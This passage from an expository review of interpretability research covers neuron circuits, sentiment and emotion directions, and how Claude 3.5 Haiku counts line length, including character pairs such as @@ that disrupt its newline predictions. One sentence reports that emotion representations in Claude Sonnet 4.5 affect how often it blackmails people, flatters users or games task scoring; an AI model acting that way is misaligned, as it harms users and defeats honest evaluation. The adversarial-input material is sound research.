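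Results like these led many researchers to turn to learned features, usually found with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that the field gave up on neurons too soon. They compared how many neurons and how many learned features are needed to account for the same behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

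The behaviour was again subject-verb agreement, in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". The researchers paired each sentence with one that had the subject's number reversed, and measured the gap m between the scores of the right and wrong verb forms. They used 300 pairs of each of four sentence types to choose a circuit and 40 more to test it. The circuit was the k units with the highest estimated influence on m, counting a neuron separately at each word position.

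To test a circuit, they fixed every unit outside it at its average value and measured the gap that remained. With m(∅) for the gap when all units are fixed,

faithfulness = (m(circuit alone) − m(∅)) / (m(full model) − m(∅))

Completeness uses the same formula but fixes the circuit and leaves the other units running, so a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. For example, if the full gap is 4, the gap with all units fixed is 0, and the gap with only the circuit running is 3.6, then faithfulness is 0.9. If fixing the circuit leaves a gap of 0.2, completeness is 0.05.

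Two changes to earlier practice account for the result. Earlier comparisons had set learned features against the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, which are no more likely to be individually meaningful than BERT's 768 numbers. Using the hidden neurons instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The researchers also replaced the usual estimate of influence, which averages gradients over several steps, with a method called RelP. It holds the nonlinear parts of the model constant at their values for the given sentence, takes one gradient, and multiplies it by the difference in activation between the sentence and its partner.

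With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and circuits of neurons did as well as circuits of the same size built from learned features. Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the model. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations only approximately, and the part it misses has no interpretation.

The second experiment looked at a two-step question, such as the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Tracing found 257 influential neurons for this question. The researchers sorted the 23 with meaningful descriptions into six groups, including groups for Dallas, Texas, saying a capital and saying Austin. Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for "state". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state.

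The most influential neuron in the "say a capital" group is described as responding to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues scaled this single neuron's activation by factors from 0 to 2 on 50 questions about state capitals. In a majority of cases, they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from Austin to Texas.

This is much better causal evidence than Huang and colleagues found for GPT-2, but Arora and colleagues asked how few neurons a task needs, while the earlier critics asked whether a neuron means one thing across all text. A circuit of 200 neurons can control verb agreement even if each neuron also takes part in fifty other tasks, since templated sentences never involve those tasks. The labels in the Dallas example also come from automatic descriptions, chosen for how well a model could predict activations from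 them, and the 23 neurons were the ones whose descriptions made sense.

A small set of neurons is not necessarily easy to follow either. When the researchers traced the connections among the 1,000 most influential neurons for verb agreement, they needed about 100,000 connections to get faithfulness above 0.8. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. By contrast, removing a single unit from the LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied reduced agreement accuracy to chance.

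### Activity below zero

Older models used a nonlinear function that turned every negative input into exactly zero, so a neuron with a value below zero was inactive. Most current models use smoother functions that give small negative outputs for negative inputs. With GELU, one such function, an input of −0.75 gives an output of −0.17, while −3 gives −0.004. Many studies of neurons treat any value below zero as inactivity, so two tokens can both be counted as "off" at a neuron and still have different effects on the model.

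In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use this range. They selected neurons whose values before the nonlinear function are distributed least like a bell curve. These neurons tend to give very different values to tokens with similar residual streams. One of them, in Pythia 1.4B, separates the preposition "for" from the article "the". In eight of the ten pairs it separated most in a sample, both values were negative.

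In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, the researchers then set only the negative values to zero in about 1 per cent of the neurons in each layer. To worsen general prediction by the same amount using the neurons with the most ordinary distributions, they had to alter between 20 and 50 per cent of them. Yet only the 1 per cent intervention caused large drops on two tests in which the model must prefer a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. In Llama, the extra errors involved articles, auxiliary verbs, particles and punctuation, and the intervention had the largest effect in the early layers.

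The matched comparison makes this strong evidence that a small share of neurons matters especially for grammar, but it doesn't help identify what each neuron does. Kong and colleagues describe the neurons as general carriers of grammatical information, and the damage affects many constructions at once. Their results also cast some doubt on the explanations of GPT-2's neurons, since a test that counts only activations above zero would miss anything those neurons do when their activations are negative.

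The smooth function complicates steering a neuron with text. Lowering the input from 0 to −0.75 lowers the output from 0 to −0.17, but lowering the input further brings the output back towards 0, so a text that lowers the input more can change the output less.

### Raising a neuron without its property

If a neuron responds to several features, a writer can activate it in several ways. In examples from Huang and colleagues, a neuron explained as "days of the week" is active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, and one explained as four-digit years is active in a sentence about revamping a website. If the explanations were right, these ordinary sentences would be targeted inputs. But if the first neuron represents several other things as well as days of the week, its activation may be warranted, and the explanation is incomplete.

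A neuron's effect on the output depends on how later layers use it. Suppose a later layer detects "social security" by adding the activations of three neurons, A, B and C, and responds when the total exceeds 5.5. The values below are invented.

| Text | A | B | C | Total | Detector responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | yes |
| A phrase that shares only A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | no |
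| A phrase that shares A and B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | yes |

The middle phrase raises A to more than twice its value for "social security", but doesn't trigger the detector. An experimenter who measured only A would report a success, then find that the output hadn't risen with it. The last phrase falsely triggers the detector although A is lower. Since the sum of the three real neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from the other phrases in the sample, phrases like the last one must be rare in ordinary text, though a search that optimised the wording might find some.

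Context neurons are more promising because they come closer to having one meaning. A French name in an English sentence raises the French neuron's activation, which fits the definition of a targeted input quite well. To count as an exploit, the input would also have to make French words more likely afterwards through that neuron. This seems more plausible in the smallest Pythia model than in the largest, where removing one neuron hardly affected predictions on French text.

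Redundancy makes the effect even harder to predict. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicates among the universal neurons, as well as prediction and suppression neurons for the same tokens. A phrase that activates a year-predicting neuron may also activate neurons that suppress years, so the net change could be positive or negative.

The "say a capital" neuron in Llama has the strongest known link to an output of any neuron described here, because scaling it alone often changes the answer. To change the answer through the input text instead, someone would have to word a question so that it still asks for a capital but gives this neuron the wrong value and leaves the other "say a capital" neurons too weak to compensate.

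## Sentiment in transformers

A transformer could keep its estimate of sentiment in one neuron, as the recurrent model of 2017 seemed to, or spread it over many units. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) searched the residual streams of GPT-2 and Pythia models and found that a single direction, which draws on many channels, carries most of the sentiment signal. The published version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), repeats parts of the study on Gemma, Qwen, StableLM and Mistral models.

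### Finding the direction

The researchers filled in the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and verb were either both favourable, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or both unfavourable. They recorded the residual stream at the adjective and looked for a direction that separated the two groups. One simple method subtracts the average unfavourable vector from the average favourable one and scales the result to length 1.

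Suppose that the residual stream had only two channels, with these invented values for four adjectives:

| Adjective | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Sentiment reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 11 | −2 | 5 |
| nice | −5 | 10 | 5 |
| dreadful | 5 | −10 | −5 |
| bad | −11 | 2 | −5 |

Neither channel alone separates praise from criticism, since channel 1 is higher for "dreadful" than for "nice" and channel 2 is higher for "bad" than for "wonderful". The difference between the average favourable vector, (3, 4), and the average unfavourable one, (−3, −4), gives a direction that does. This difference is (6, 8), which has length 10, so the direction is d = (0.6, 0.8). A word's sentiment reading, shown in the last column, is 0.6 times channel 1 plus 0.8 times channel 2. The perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6), separates the two strong words from the two mild ones, so the same two channels hold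 both sentiment and strength.

Ablating the direction removes a word's sentiment reading and leaves the rest of its vector unchanged. In this example, "bad" moves from (−11, 2) to (−8, 6), and "nice" moves to the same point, so later layers can no longer distinguish the two words. Patching replaces one word's reading with another's. Giving "bad" the +5 reading of "nice" moves it to (−5, 10), the vector for "nice".

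Tigges and colleagues compared five ways of finding the direction. K-means sorts the vectors into two clusters without using labels, while another method trains a logistic regression. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts the direction until patching along it changes the model's answers as much as possible. In the first layer of Pythia 2.8B, the five directions had cosine similarities between 0.70 and 0.999, where 1 means identical, while a random direction scored below 0.02. The methods agreed less in some other models. In StableLM 3B, the similarity between the DAS and k-means directions was only 0.30.

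The direction also tracks sentiment in ordinary web text, at least at its extremes. The researchers took the 0.1 per cent of tokens with the highest readings in GPT-2 small and the 0.1 per cent with the lowest, and used GPT-4 to classify their sentiment. GPT-4's labels matched the readings 81 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the method. Tokens with middling readings were mostly neutral. In a larger model, a direction fitted to 60 English adjectives also gave sensible readings for the opening of *Harry Potter* in French.

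### Overwriting the direction

To test whether the models use the direction, Tigges and colleagues patched it in Pythia 1.4B. They used toy film reviews with adjectives they had not used to find the direction, and 460 pairs of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They ended each Stanford prompt with "Review Sentiment:" and compared the model's scores for "Positive" and "Negative". They kept only phrases that the model had classified correctly. The table gives the percentage of answers that patching reversed, in the layer where each method worked best.

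| Direction | Toy reviews | Stanford phrases |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100.0 | 53.5 |
| Logistic regression | 86.4 | 16.8 |
| k-means | 72.7 | 14.8 |
| Random | 0.0 | 0.6 |

The random direction shows that the effect is specific. However, the simpler methods reverse only about one Stanford answer in six or seven, so the strongest result on real reviews depends on DAS. DAS has an advantage because it chooses its direction by the same effect the test measures, though it did so on toy reviews. Tigges and colleagues warn that it can overfit and push activations into states that normal text doesn't produce. Allowing DAS two or three dimensions instead of one lowered its score on the Stanford phrases, which supports the claim that the part the two kinds of text share is one-dimensional.

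Ablation had a larger effect because it covered every token and every layer. Pythia 2.8B's accuracy fell from 100 to 62 per cent (chance is 50) on Stanford sentences that contain at least one comma and that the model had classified correctly before ablation. The gap between the scores of the right and wrong labels shrank by 71 per cent. Ablating random directions changed both figures by less than 1 per cent. On longer IMDB reviews, accuracy fell from 100 to 57 per cent. The 2023 version reports the same Stanford result as a 76 per cent loss of above-chance accuracy (38 of 50 points).

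The researchers also used the direction to change what GPT-2 small wrote. They gave the model one enthusiastic prompt about a film and subtracted increasing multiples of the direction from the residual stream. The continuations became steadily more negative but stayed fairly coherent.

### Sentiment gathered at commas and names

When a transformer completes "This movie is", it can attend directly to "incredible" and "enjoyed" earlier in the text. GPT-2 small does this, but it also uses an indirect route in which two middle-layer attention heads copy sentiment from the adjective and verb to the second "movie", a neutral word, and later heads read it from there. Tigges and colleagues call this gathering of information at neutral tokens the summarisation motif.

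They studied it further in Pythia 2.8B with short stories about two characters who have opposite tastes. In one story, Carl hates parties and avoids them. The next sentence begins "Jack loves parties," and says he joins in whenever he can. Both are invited to a gala, and the text breaks off at "Jack feels very". The model should score "excited" above "nervous". The heads that most affected the answer attended mainly to the second "Jack" and to "feels". From those two words, heads attended mainly to the comma after "Jack loves parties". The sentiment therefore travels from the phrase to the comma, then to the name or "feels", and then to the answer.

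To separate the comma's contribution from that of the emotive words, the researchers paired each story with one in which the two characters' preferences were swapped. They ran the model on one story and overwrote some of its attention value vectors, the content that heads copy, with those from the other. They also froze the attention weights, since the model could otherwise have stopped attending to a comma whose content had changed. They then measured the change in the gap between the scores of "excited" and "nervous":

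- Overwriting the phrases before the commas, while holding the commas and full stops at their original values, changed the gap by 38 per cent.
- Overwriting only the commas and full stops changed it by 37 per cent.
- Overwriting all the value vectors changed it by 75 per cent.

So punctuation accounted for half of the effect, although a comma has no sentiment. This share varied across six other models. In Mistral 7B, punctuation alone changed the gap by 100 per cent and the phrases alone changed it by 16 per cent. The phrases mattered more in Gemma 2B, where they changed the gap by 68 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for punctuation.

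The model relied more on punctuation when more text followed it. The researchers inserted irrelevant sentences about hats and walks after each statement of preference, then compared the effect of overwriting the full stops with that of overwriting the phrases before them. Overwriting the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of overwriting the phrases when there was no extra text, and 1.15 times the effect when there were 22 extra tokens.

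The same pattern appears in real reviews. On the Stanford sentences, ablating the sentiment direction only at commas reduced accuracy from 100 to 82 per cent. Ablating it everywhere reduced accuracy by 38 points, so the commas accounted for 47 per cent of the effect. Replacing the entire residual stream at each comma with its average, which removes everything specific to that comma, lowered accuracy by only one more point. Almost everything the model needed from the commas for this task therefore lay along the sentiment direction.

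### Neurons that respond to negation

In a phrase like "Don't doubt it", the word "doubt" should first register as negative and then change. Tigges and colleagues tracked sentiment readings through the layers of GPT-2 small for 27 negated examples. In 26 of them, the reading at the negated word along the k-means direction changed sign between the first and tenth layers.

MLP neurons whose output weights are closely aligned with the sentiment direction may do some of this work. For a few of these neurons, the researchers looked up the texts that activate them most. One neuron responds to negative words after contractions such as "didn't", another to "but" after "not bad", and a third to "however" after something negative. Their main example is neuron 1605 in layer 3 (L3N1605), which is active on "hesitate" after a negation.

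The neuron's activation differs between "I would not hesitate" and "I would always hesitate", and the difference can be traced to earlier parts of the network. An attention head in layer 1 is one of the main sources. At "hesitate", it attends to the previous token if that token is "not", but doesn't if it is "always". A neuron in layer 2 that is active on words such as "not", "no" and "don't" also contributes. It is also active on "hesitate" in "I would always hesitate", so "negation neuron" would be an incomplete name for it.

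L3N1605 adds a(v · d) to the sentiment reading, where a is its activation and v is its value vector. As an invented example, suppose that the reading at "hesitate" starts at −1, that v · d is 0.4, and that the neuron's activation is 4 after "not" and 0 after "always". The reading then rises to 0.6 in "I would not hesitate" and stays at −1 in "I would always hesitate". Tigges and colleagues describe the neuron examples as anecdotal and don't report ablating L3N1605.

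A neuron that depends on the word just before "hesitate" should make mistakes when the meaning depends on words further back. In "I can't say I would not hesitate to go back", the first negation cancels the second, and the sentence is a warning. But "not hesitate" is unchanged, so the neuron's activation should be about the same as before and push the reading in the favourable direction. In "I would not for one moment hesitate", the word before "hesitate" is "moment", so the layer 1 head would miss the negation, although two layer 3 heads also feed the neuron and might detect it.

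Sarcasm that contains no negation gives these neurons nothing to respond to. In "Three hours on hold. Wonderful.", the word "Wonderful" should keep its positive reading unless another part of the network corrects it.

The closest example to a double negative in the 2023 version of Tigges and colleagues' paper is "I am not uncertain". The reading at "uncertain" correctly changed from negative to positive, but that takes only one reversal, so the phrase doesn't test whether the model can undo a negation. The researchers report no results for sarcasm. Both predictions would be easy to check in GPT-2 small by recording the reading and the model's sentiment classification for the same sentences.

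### Emotion neurons in larger models

Later studies replaced the single scale from unfavourable to favourable with separate emotions, and most of them again test their findings by overwriting activations. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, searched the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 for neurons that specialise in anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise. For each neuron, they measured how often it was active in dialogues labelled with each emotion, then rescaled the six rates to add up to 1. They scored the result by its entropy,

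H = −Σ p · ln p

where p is the rescaled rate for one emotion. Entropy is 0 if a neuron is active for only one emotion and 1.79 if it is equally active for all six. For example, a neuron that is active on 30 per cent of tokens in angry dialogues and 6 per cent of tokens in each of the others has rescaled rates of 0.5 for anger and 0.1 for each other emotion, so H is 1.50.

The researchers counted the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy as emotion neurons. In the smaller model, the groups ranged from 1,070 neurons for surprise to 1,882 for anger, with much overlap. The sentiment unit found in 2017 was a single neuron.

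The effect of masking an emotion's neurons varied widely with the emotion and the model. In the 8B model, masking the disgust neurons reduced accuracy on disgust from 96.11 to 37.22 per cent, but masking the happiness neurons hardly affected accuracy on happiness, and masking the anger neurons slightly improved accuracy on anger. In the 70B model, masking the surprise neurons reduced accuracy on surprise from 93.17 to 73.83 per cent, while masking the disgust neurons barely changed accuracy on disgust.

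Lee and colleagues suggest that other neurons compensate when a group is missing. Some groups may also never have had much influence, since the method selects neurons based only on when they are active, not on what their output does. It also treats every negative value as inactivity, although small negative activations matter for grammar in the same 8B model. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues likewise describe the results of ordinary masking as counterintuitive in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (2026).

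Results were more consistent in three models that take speech as input. In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) found that switching off the neurons selected for one emotion mainly harmed recognition of that emotion. Amplifying them biased the models' answers towards it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) used other interventions to control which emotion a model inferred from a text. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* (2025) describes interventions that made a model's own replies emotional.

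In *Lost in Activations*, Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026) report that in XLM-R, a multilingual model they had trained further to classify emotions, joy is spread over many units and sadness is concentrated in a few. They ran no ablations, so their evidence is only correlational. Their "neurons" are output channels, like those in the BERT study. The classifier scored only 0.35 to 0.44 out of 1 in the four languages they analysed, so its units may be a poor guide to how a good classifier works.

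### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The largest study of emotion directions uses a production model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". They used the same difference-of-averages method to find one direction for each emotion, averaging the residual stream over that emotion's stories, starting at the fiftieth token, and subtracting the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation found in neutral text, because these sometimes affected the readings.

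The researchers then tested whether the directions influence the model's stated preferences. They had it choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and used its choices to score each activity with Elo, the chess rating system. Activities with higher scores tended to have higher readings on the "blissful" direction (a correlation of 0.71) and lower readings on the "hostile" direction (−0.74).

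They then added one emotion's vector at the tokens describing half of the activities and left the other half unchanged. Adding "blissful" raised the altered activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that started level with its rival would then win about 77 per cent of comparisons with "blissful" added and 15 per cent with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the size of the shift closely followed the original correlation (r = 0.85), so it is unlikely that just any large vector would have had the same effect.

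Sofroniew and colleagues also report that these representations affect how often the model blackmails people, flatters users or games the scoring of a task. They call the resulting patterns "functional emotions" and say these patterns don't imply that the model feels anything.

The directions represent whichever emotion is relevant at the current token. They don't by themselves keep a lasting record of how any character feels, but the model can recover that information by attending to earlier tokens, much as Pythia retrieves sentiment from an earlier comma. A false reading would therefore matter only as long as later attention heads attended to the token that held it.

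### Changing the text instead

Sofroniew and colleagues also changed the readings by changing only the input text. In one template, a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol for back pain, and only the number of milligrams varies. The readings on the emotion directions, taken just before the model's reply, shifted as the dose went from safe to dangerous. Other prompts raised the expected readings without naming an emotion, such as a message about a dog's death, which raised the reading for "sad".

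These tests are good evidence that the directions respond to meaning as well as to emotive words. The prompts are not targeted inputs, because a dangerous dose should raise the reading on "afraid". The tests also measure only activations. They show that text can change the readings, and the preference experiment shows that overwriting the readings can change the output, but neither follows one prompt through both steps.

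The punctuation results suggest another text to try. A transformer's tokens receive information only from earlier tokens, so a comma cannot reflect what comes after it. Here is an invented review:

*The soup was superb, the staff were charming, the garden was lovely, and I was ill for a week.*

All three commas should hold favourable readings, and the bad news comes after the last one. If the model relied mainly on commas, it would label the review favourable. It would be using a correct reading at the wrong time, like the LSTM that applied the outer subject's number to the inner verb. This error is far from certain, since Pythia 2.8B still classified 82 per cent of the Stanford sentences correctly with sentiment removed from every comma. If the error did occur, a researcher could ablate the sentiment direction at the three commas and check whether the label changed to unfavourable.

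## Line length in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the character pairs that disrupt it

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, decides where to break a line. The Anthropic researchers studied a simpler property than sentiment, the number of characters in the current line. They then used their description to find a two-character string that disrupts the model's line breaking. Their work came closer than the studies of sentiment in transformers to following one text from a changed reading to a changed output.

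One LSTM cell from 2015 appeared to count down to the end of the line. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the count lies on a curve through several dimensions, and many attention heads build and read it.

### What the model has to work out

Old emails, source code and scanned documents often have a maximum line width, which a reader has to infer. This invented passage stops partway through its third line:

```
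The ferry leaves the island at
nine and reaches the harbour
before noon, when the
```

The first line has 30 characters, so the width is at least 30. Adding a space and the next word, "nine", would have made it 35, but "nine" went onto a new line, so the width is at most 34. The third line has 21 characters, which leaves room for 9 to 13 more. If the next word is "market", it takes up 7 characters with its space, so it fits. "Delicatessens" takes up 14, so a newline has to come first.

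A person can see roughly how much room is left on a line, but the model receives only a list of token numbers. It has to learn how many characters each token contains, add up the characters since the last newline, infer the line width from earlier lines, subtract the count from that width, and compare the remainder with the length of a word it has not yet written.

Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line.

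The main example is a short passage about engineers choosing a metal, wrapped at 50 characters. Its last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 characters. Adding "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should predict a newline. In a companion prompt, the atomic number is 50 and adding "tin" would bring the line to 46, so the model should write the word.

### Ten features and one curve

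A linear probe on the residual stream after the second layer accounts for 98.5 per cent of the variation in the character count (R² = 0.985). The probe's success doesn't show how the model stores the count, and a single direction, like the one for sentiment, is only part of that representation.

The researchers looked for the count with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The crosscoder had learned 10 million features from Haiku, and ten of them respond to overlapping ranges of the count. At the word "called" in the aluminum prompt, two of the ten are active, one for about 35 to 55 characters and the other for about 45 to 65. Two features are active for most counts, and their relative strengths locate the count more precisely than either does alone. The ranges get wider as the count rises, so the model's estimate is less precise on long lines.

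They also averaged the residual stream over all tokens with the same count, which gave one point for each count from 1 to 150. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, showed that six directions account for 95 per cent of the variance. The points form a single twisting curve in those six dimensions, and the count rises from one end to the other. The ten features lie at intervals along the curve, and mixtures of neighbouring features closely reproduce the stretches between them.

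One dimension would be too few for two reasons. First, if the counts were evenly spaced along a straight ray, the step between 42 and 43 would have to be larger than the noise, so the vector for 150 would have to be 150 steps long. Second, transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it, which removes most differences in length and leaves differences in direction, but all vectors on a ray have the same direction. On a curve, all 150 vectors can have about the same length and still point in different directions.

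The second reason is that the model has to compare the count with the width. An attention head compares two vectors by multiplying them together. If the count i and the width k were single numbers, the result would depend on i × k. A count of 40 on a 50-character line and a count of 20 on a 100-character line would both give 2,000, although the first line is nearly full and the second is mostly empty.

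Points on a circle avoid this problem. Suppose that the query places the count i at an angle of a × i, and the key places the width k at an angle of a × (k − 5). Multiplying the two unit vectors gives the cosine of the angle between them:

score = cos(a(k − 5 − i))

The score is highest when five characters remain, whatever the line width. One slow circle gives a broad peak, and adding a faster circle sharpens it. The table gives invented values for a width of 50, with a slow circle that turns 2 degrees per character and a fast one that turns 10 degrees.

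| Characters so far | Slow circle | Fast circle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 35 | 0.94 | −0.17 | 0.38 |
| 27 | 0.81 | −1.00 | −0.10 |
| 9 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Each circle takes two dimensions, so a six-dimensional space has room for three. Circles approximate Haiku's curve well but not exactly, partly because its ranges widen. A set of circles explains at most 10 per cent less of the variance than the best directions spanning the same number of dimensions.

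The last row of the table shows a side effect. At 9 characters, the fast circle has made a full turn from its peak, so the average partly recovers although the end of the line is far away. Haiku's count has the same flaw, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. As two counts get further apart, the similarity between their vectors falls below zero and then rises again. Ringing occurs whenever many points that should resemble only their neighbours have to share a few dimensions. It is a form of the interference that superposition causes.

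Attention weights suppress most of the ringing because they depend exponentially on the scores. Suppose the head multiplies the average in the table by 10 to get the newline's score, and the only other token always scores 8. The newline then receives 88 per cent of the attention at 45 characters and 19 per cent at 9 characters.

### Heads that detect the end of the line

Haiku records the width of each finished line at the newline that ends it, using a separate set of features for the number of characters between consecutive newlines. Later attention heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, match the current character count with this stored width to determine how much room is left on the line.

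In the residual stream, the directions for character counts and line widths are only weakly related, with a highest cosine similarity of about 0.25 according to the archival version of *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026). After a boundary head applies its query and key matrices, the highest similarity is close to 1, occurring where the count is slightly less than the width. A randomly chosen head from the same layer shows almost no such pattern. The boundary head therefore attends strongly to the previous newline when the line is nearly full, and the same weights work for any width.

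The output of a single boundary head doesn't always identify how many characters remain in the line. One head gives much the same output with 5 characters left as with 17. The heads work in groups of about three, and each head in a group has its own offset and is most sensitive over a different range. The sum of their outputs traces a two-dimensional curve on which each number of remaining characters has its own position. These two dimensions account for 92 per cent of the variance.

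### Whether the next word fits

Late in the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions. Each case can therefore be plotted as a point (r, w), where r is the number of characters remaining and w is the length of the next word, including its space. A newline is needed when w is greater than r. With 8 characters left, "tin" is at (8, 4) and "aluminum" is at (8, 9), and the straight line r = w separates them.

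In Haiku the equivalent boundary is a plane in three dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues used it to predict newlines in real text and measured an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen place where a newline belongs has a 91% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen place where it doesn't. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier would give 1. Some of the errors arise because the model expected a different word from the one that came next.

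Individual features fit this account. One late feature is active only when the next word is too long for the space left, and it raises the newline's score. In the aluminum prompt, it had more influence on the output than any other feature. Its two largest inputs were a feature that promotes the word "aluminum" and one that responds as the end of the line approaches. Other features suppress the newline when the next word only just fits.

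Haiku seems to check whether only the most likely next word fits on the line. A more thorough method would take the probability of every word that is too long to fit and give it to the newline. The researchers compared Haiku's predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without newlines, and they differed too much for Haiku to be using this method.

A newline prediction can therefore fail because the count is wrong, the width is wrong, or the model expects a different word. If an inserted string makes the newline less likely, the output alone doesn't show which of these happened.

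### How early heads build the count

Haiku's vector for each token already includes information about the token's length. In the first layer, a few attention heads turn these lengths into a rough count, each starting from the last newline. At the beginning of a line, a counting head attends only to the newline. After s tokens, it begins to spread its attention over recent tokens, up to r of them. Further along the line, the newline is out of its range.

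Tokens average about four characters. While the head attends only to the newline, it writes an estimate of about 4 × s characters. When it no longer attends to the newline at all, it writes about 4 × (s + r). It then adjusts the estimate if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

The head that Gurnee and colleagues describe in most detail attends to the newline for about four tokens, then spreads its attention over roughly the last four to eight. With s = 4 and r = 8, its estimate would be 16 characters near the start of a line and 48 further along. This is very crude, since the first and fourth tokens of a line would get the same estimate. Other heads switch at different points, so the sum of their outputs gives a more precise count. Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers raise that to 0.97.

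Each first-layer head's output varies almost entirely along a straight line, so the curve appears only when the model adds the outputs of several heads. Gurnee and colleagues report that attention heads affect the count four times as much as MLP layers, so they left the MLP layers out of this part of the analysis.

The toy countdown cell for an LSTM could restart only at a newline. Haiku's count starts at whichever token the counting heads attend to as the start of the line. This is normally a newline, but if they attended to another token in the same way, the count could start too late, even though the line's length had not changed.

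### Overwriting the count

Two experiments tested whether Haiku uses the curve. In the first, Gurnee and colleagues set the six-dimensional count subspace to zero in one early layer. The loss rose sharply where the next token was a newline and hardly changed elsewhere. For comparison, they also removed a random subspace of the same size. A subspace found this way could also hold unrelated features, but the researchers think this is less likely for the count because it is active on almost every token.

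In the second experiment, they changed the count at the end of the aluminum prompt from 42 to other values. If a is the activation, μ₄₂ is the average activation at a count of 42, and μ꜀ is the average at a new count c, the replacement is

a − μ₄₂ + μ꜀

This changes only the token's position along the curve. They made the change in three neighbouring early layers. For consistency, they set the count at "also", the word before "called", to six characters below the new count. Changing the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model predicted a newline. The same method worked on the later, two-dimensional estimate of the characters remaining.

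These experiments provide better causal evidence than exists for any of the 2015 line, quote or bracket cells. The replacement was reported for a single prompt, but the ablation covered a large sample of text. Neither experiment shows whether input text can change the count in the same way.

### Pairs of characters that draw attention away

Gurnee and colleagues looked for such a text by examining what else the attention heads that matter most for counting do in a wider range of documents. Some of these heads normally attend from a newline to the previous newline, but in certain files they attended instead to the string @@.

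These files were diffs, which the program git produces to list the changes between two versions of a file. Each block of changes has a header line that begins with line numbers between two @@ markers and often continues with a piece of code copied from the file. That code was on its own line in the original, so its length there is the number of characters after the second @@. Starting the count at @@ therefore makes sense in a diff, but not in ordinary prose.

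The researchers inserted @@ into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length. As they had predicted, the counting heads then attended to @@ as well as to the previous newline. The insertion also disrupted the newline prediction.

To test whether any odd pair of characters would have the same effect, the researchers inserted 180 pairs at the same two positions in the prompt. Half of the pairs repeated one character. Without an insertion, Haiku gave the newline a probability of 0.79. Most pairs changed this moderately, and the newline usually remained the top prediction. Repeating a character made no clear difference.

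Seven pairs disrupted the prediction substantially:

- @@
- `>>`
- `}}`
- `||`
- `;|`
- two backticks
- a backtick followed by a comma

Most of these appear in code or separate one piece of text from another. Across the whole set, the pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads also tended to change the newline probability more.

The @@ test is closer to an exploit than the earlier cases. The researchers chose @@ because of what they knew about particular heads, and they saw both the expected change inside the model and a change in its output. By contrast, in the tests that added words to the ends of reviews, nobody recorded the sentiment neuron's value.

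However, the experiment measured where the heads attended, not the count itself. Gurnee and colleagues don't report whether the count at "called" fell from 42 after the insertion, or whether the stored width changed. These two errors would push the output in opposite directions. If the count for the current line started late, the line would seem shorter than it is and "aluminum" would seem to fit. If the count for a finished line started late, the width would seem smaller and a newline would become more likely. The heads in the published example attend from one newline to another, which suggests that they help to measure finished lines, yet the newline became less likely after the insertion.

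Code delimiters may instead disrupt the newline prediction by making the passage look less like wrapped prose, which would make the model less likely to break the line at 50 characters. They may also lower the probability it assigns to "aluminum" as the next word. Either effect could occur alongside distracted attention without being caused by it, so the correlation across pairs doesn't rule them out. A researcher could test this by rerunning the altered prompt while forcing the counting heads to use their original attention weights. If the newline prediction returned, the distraction would be the cause.

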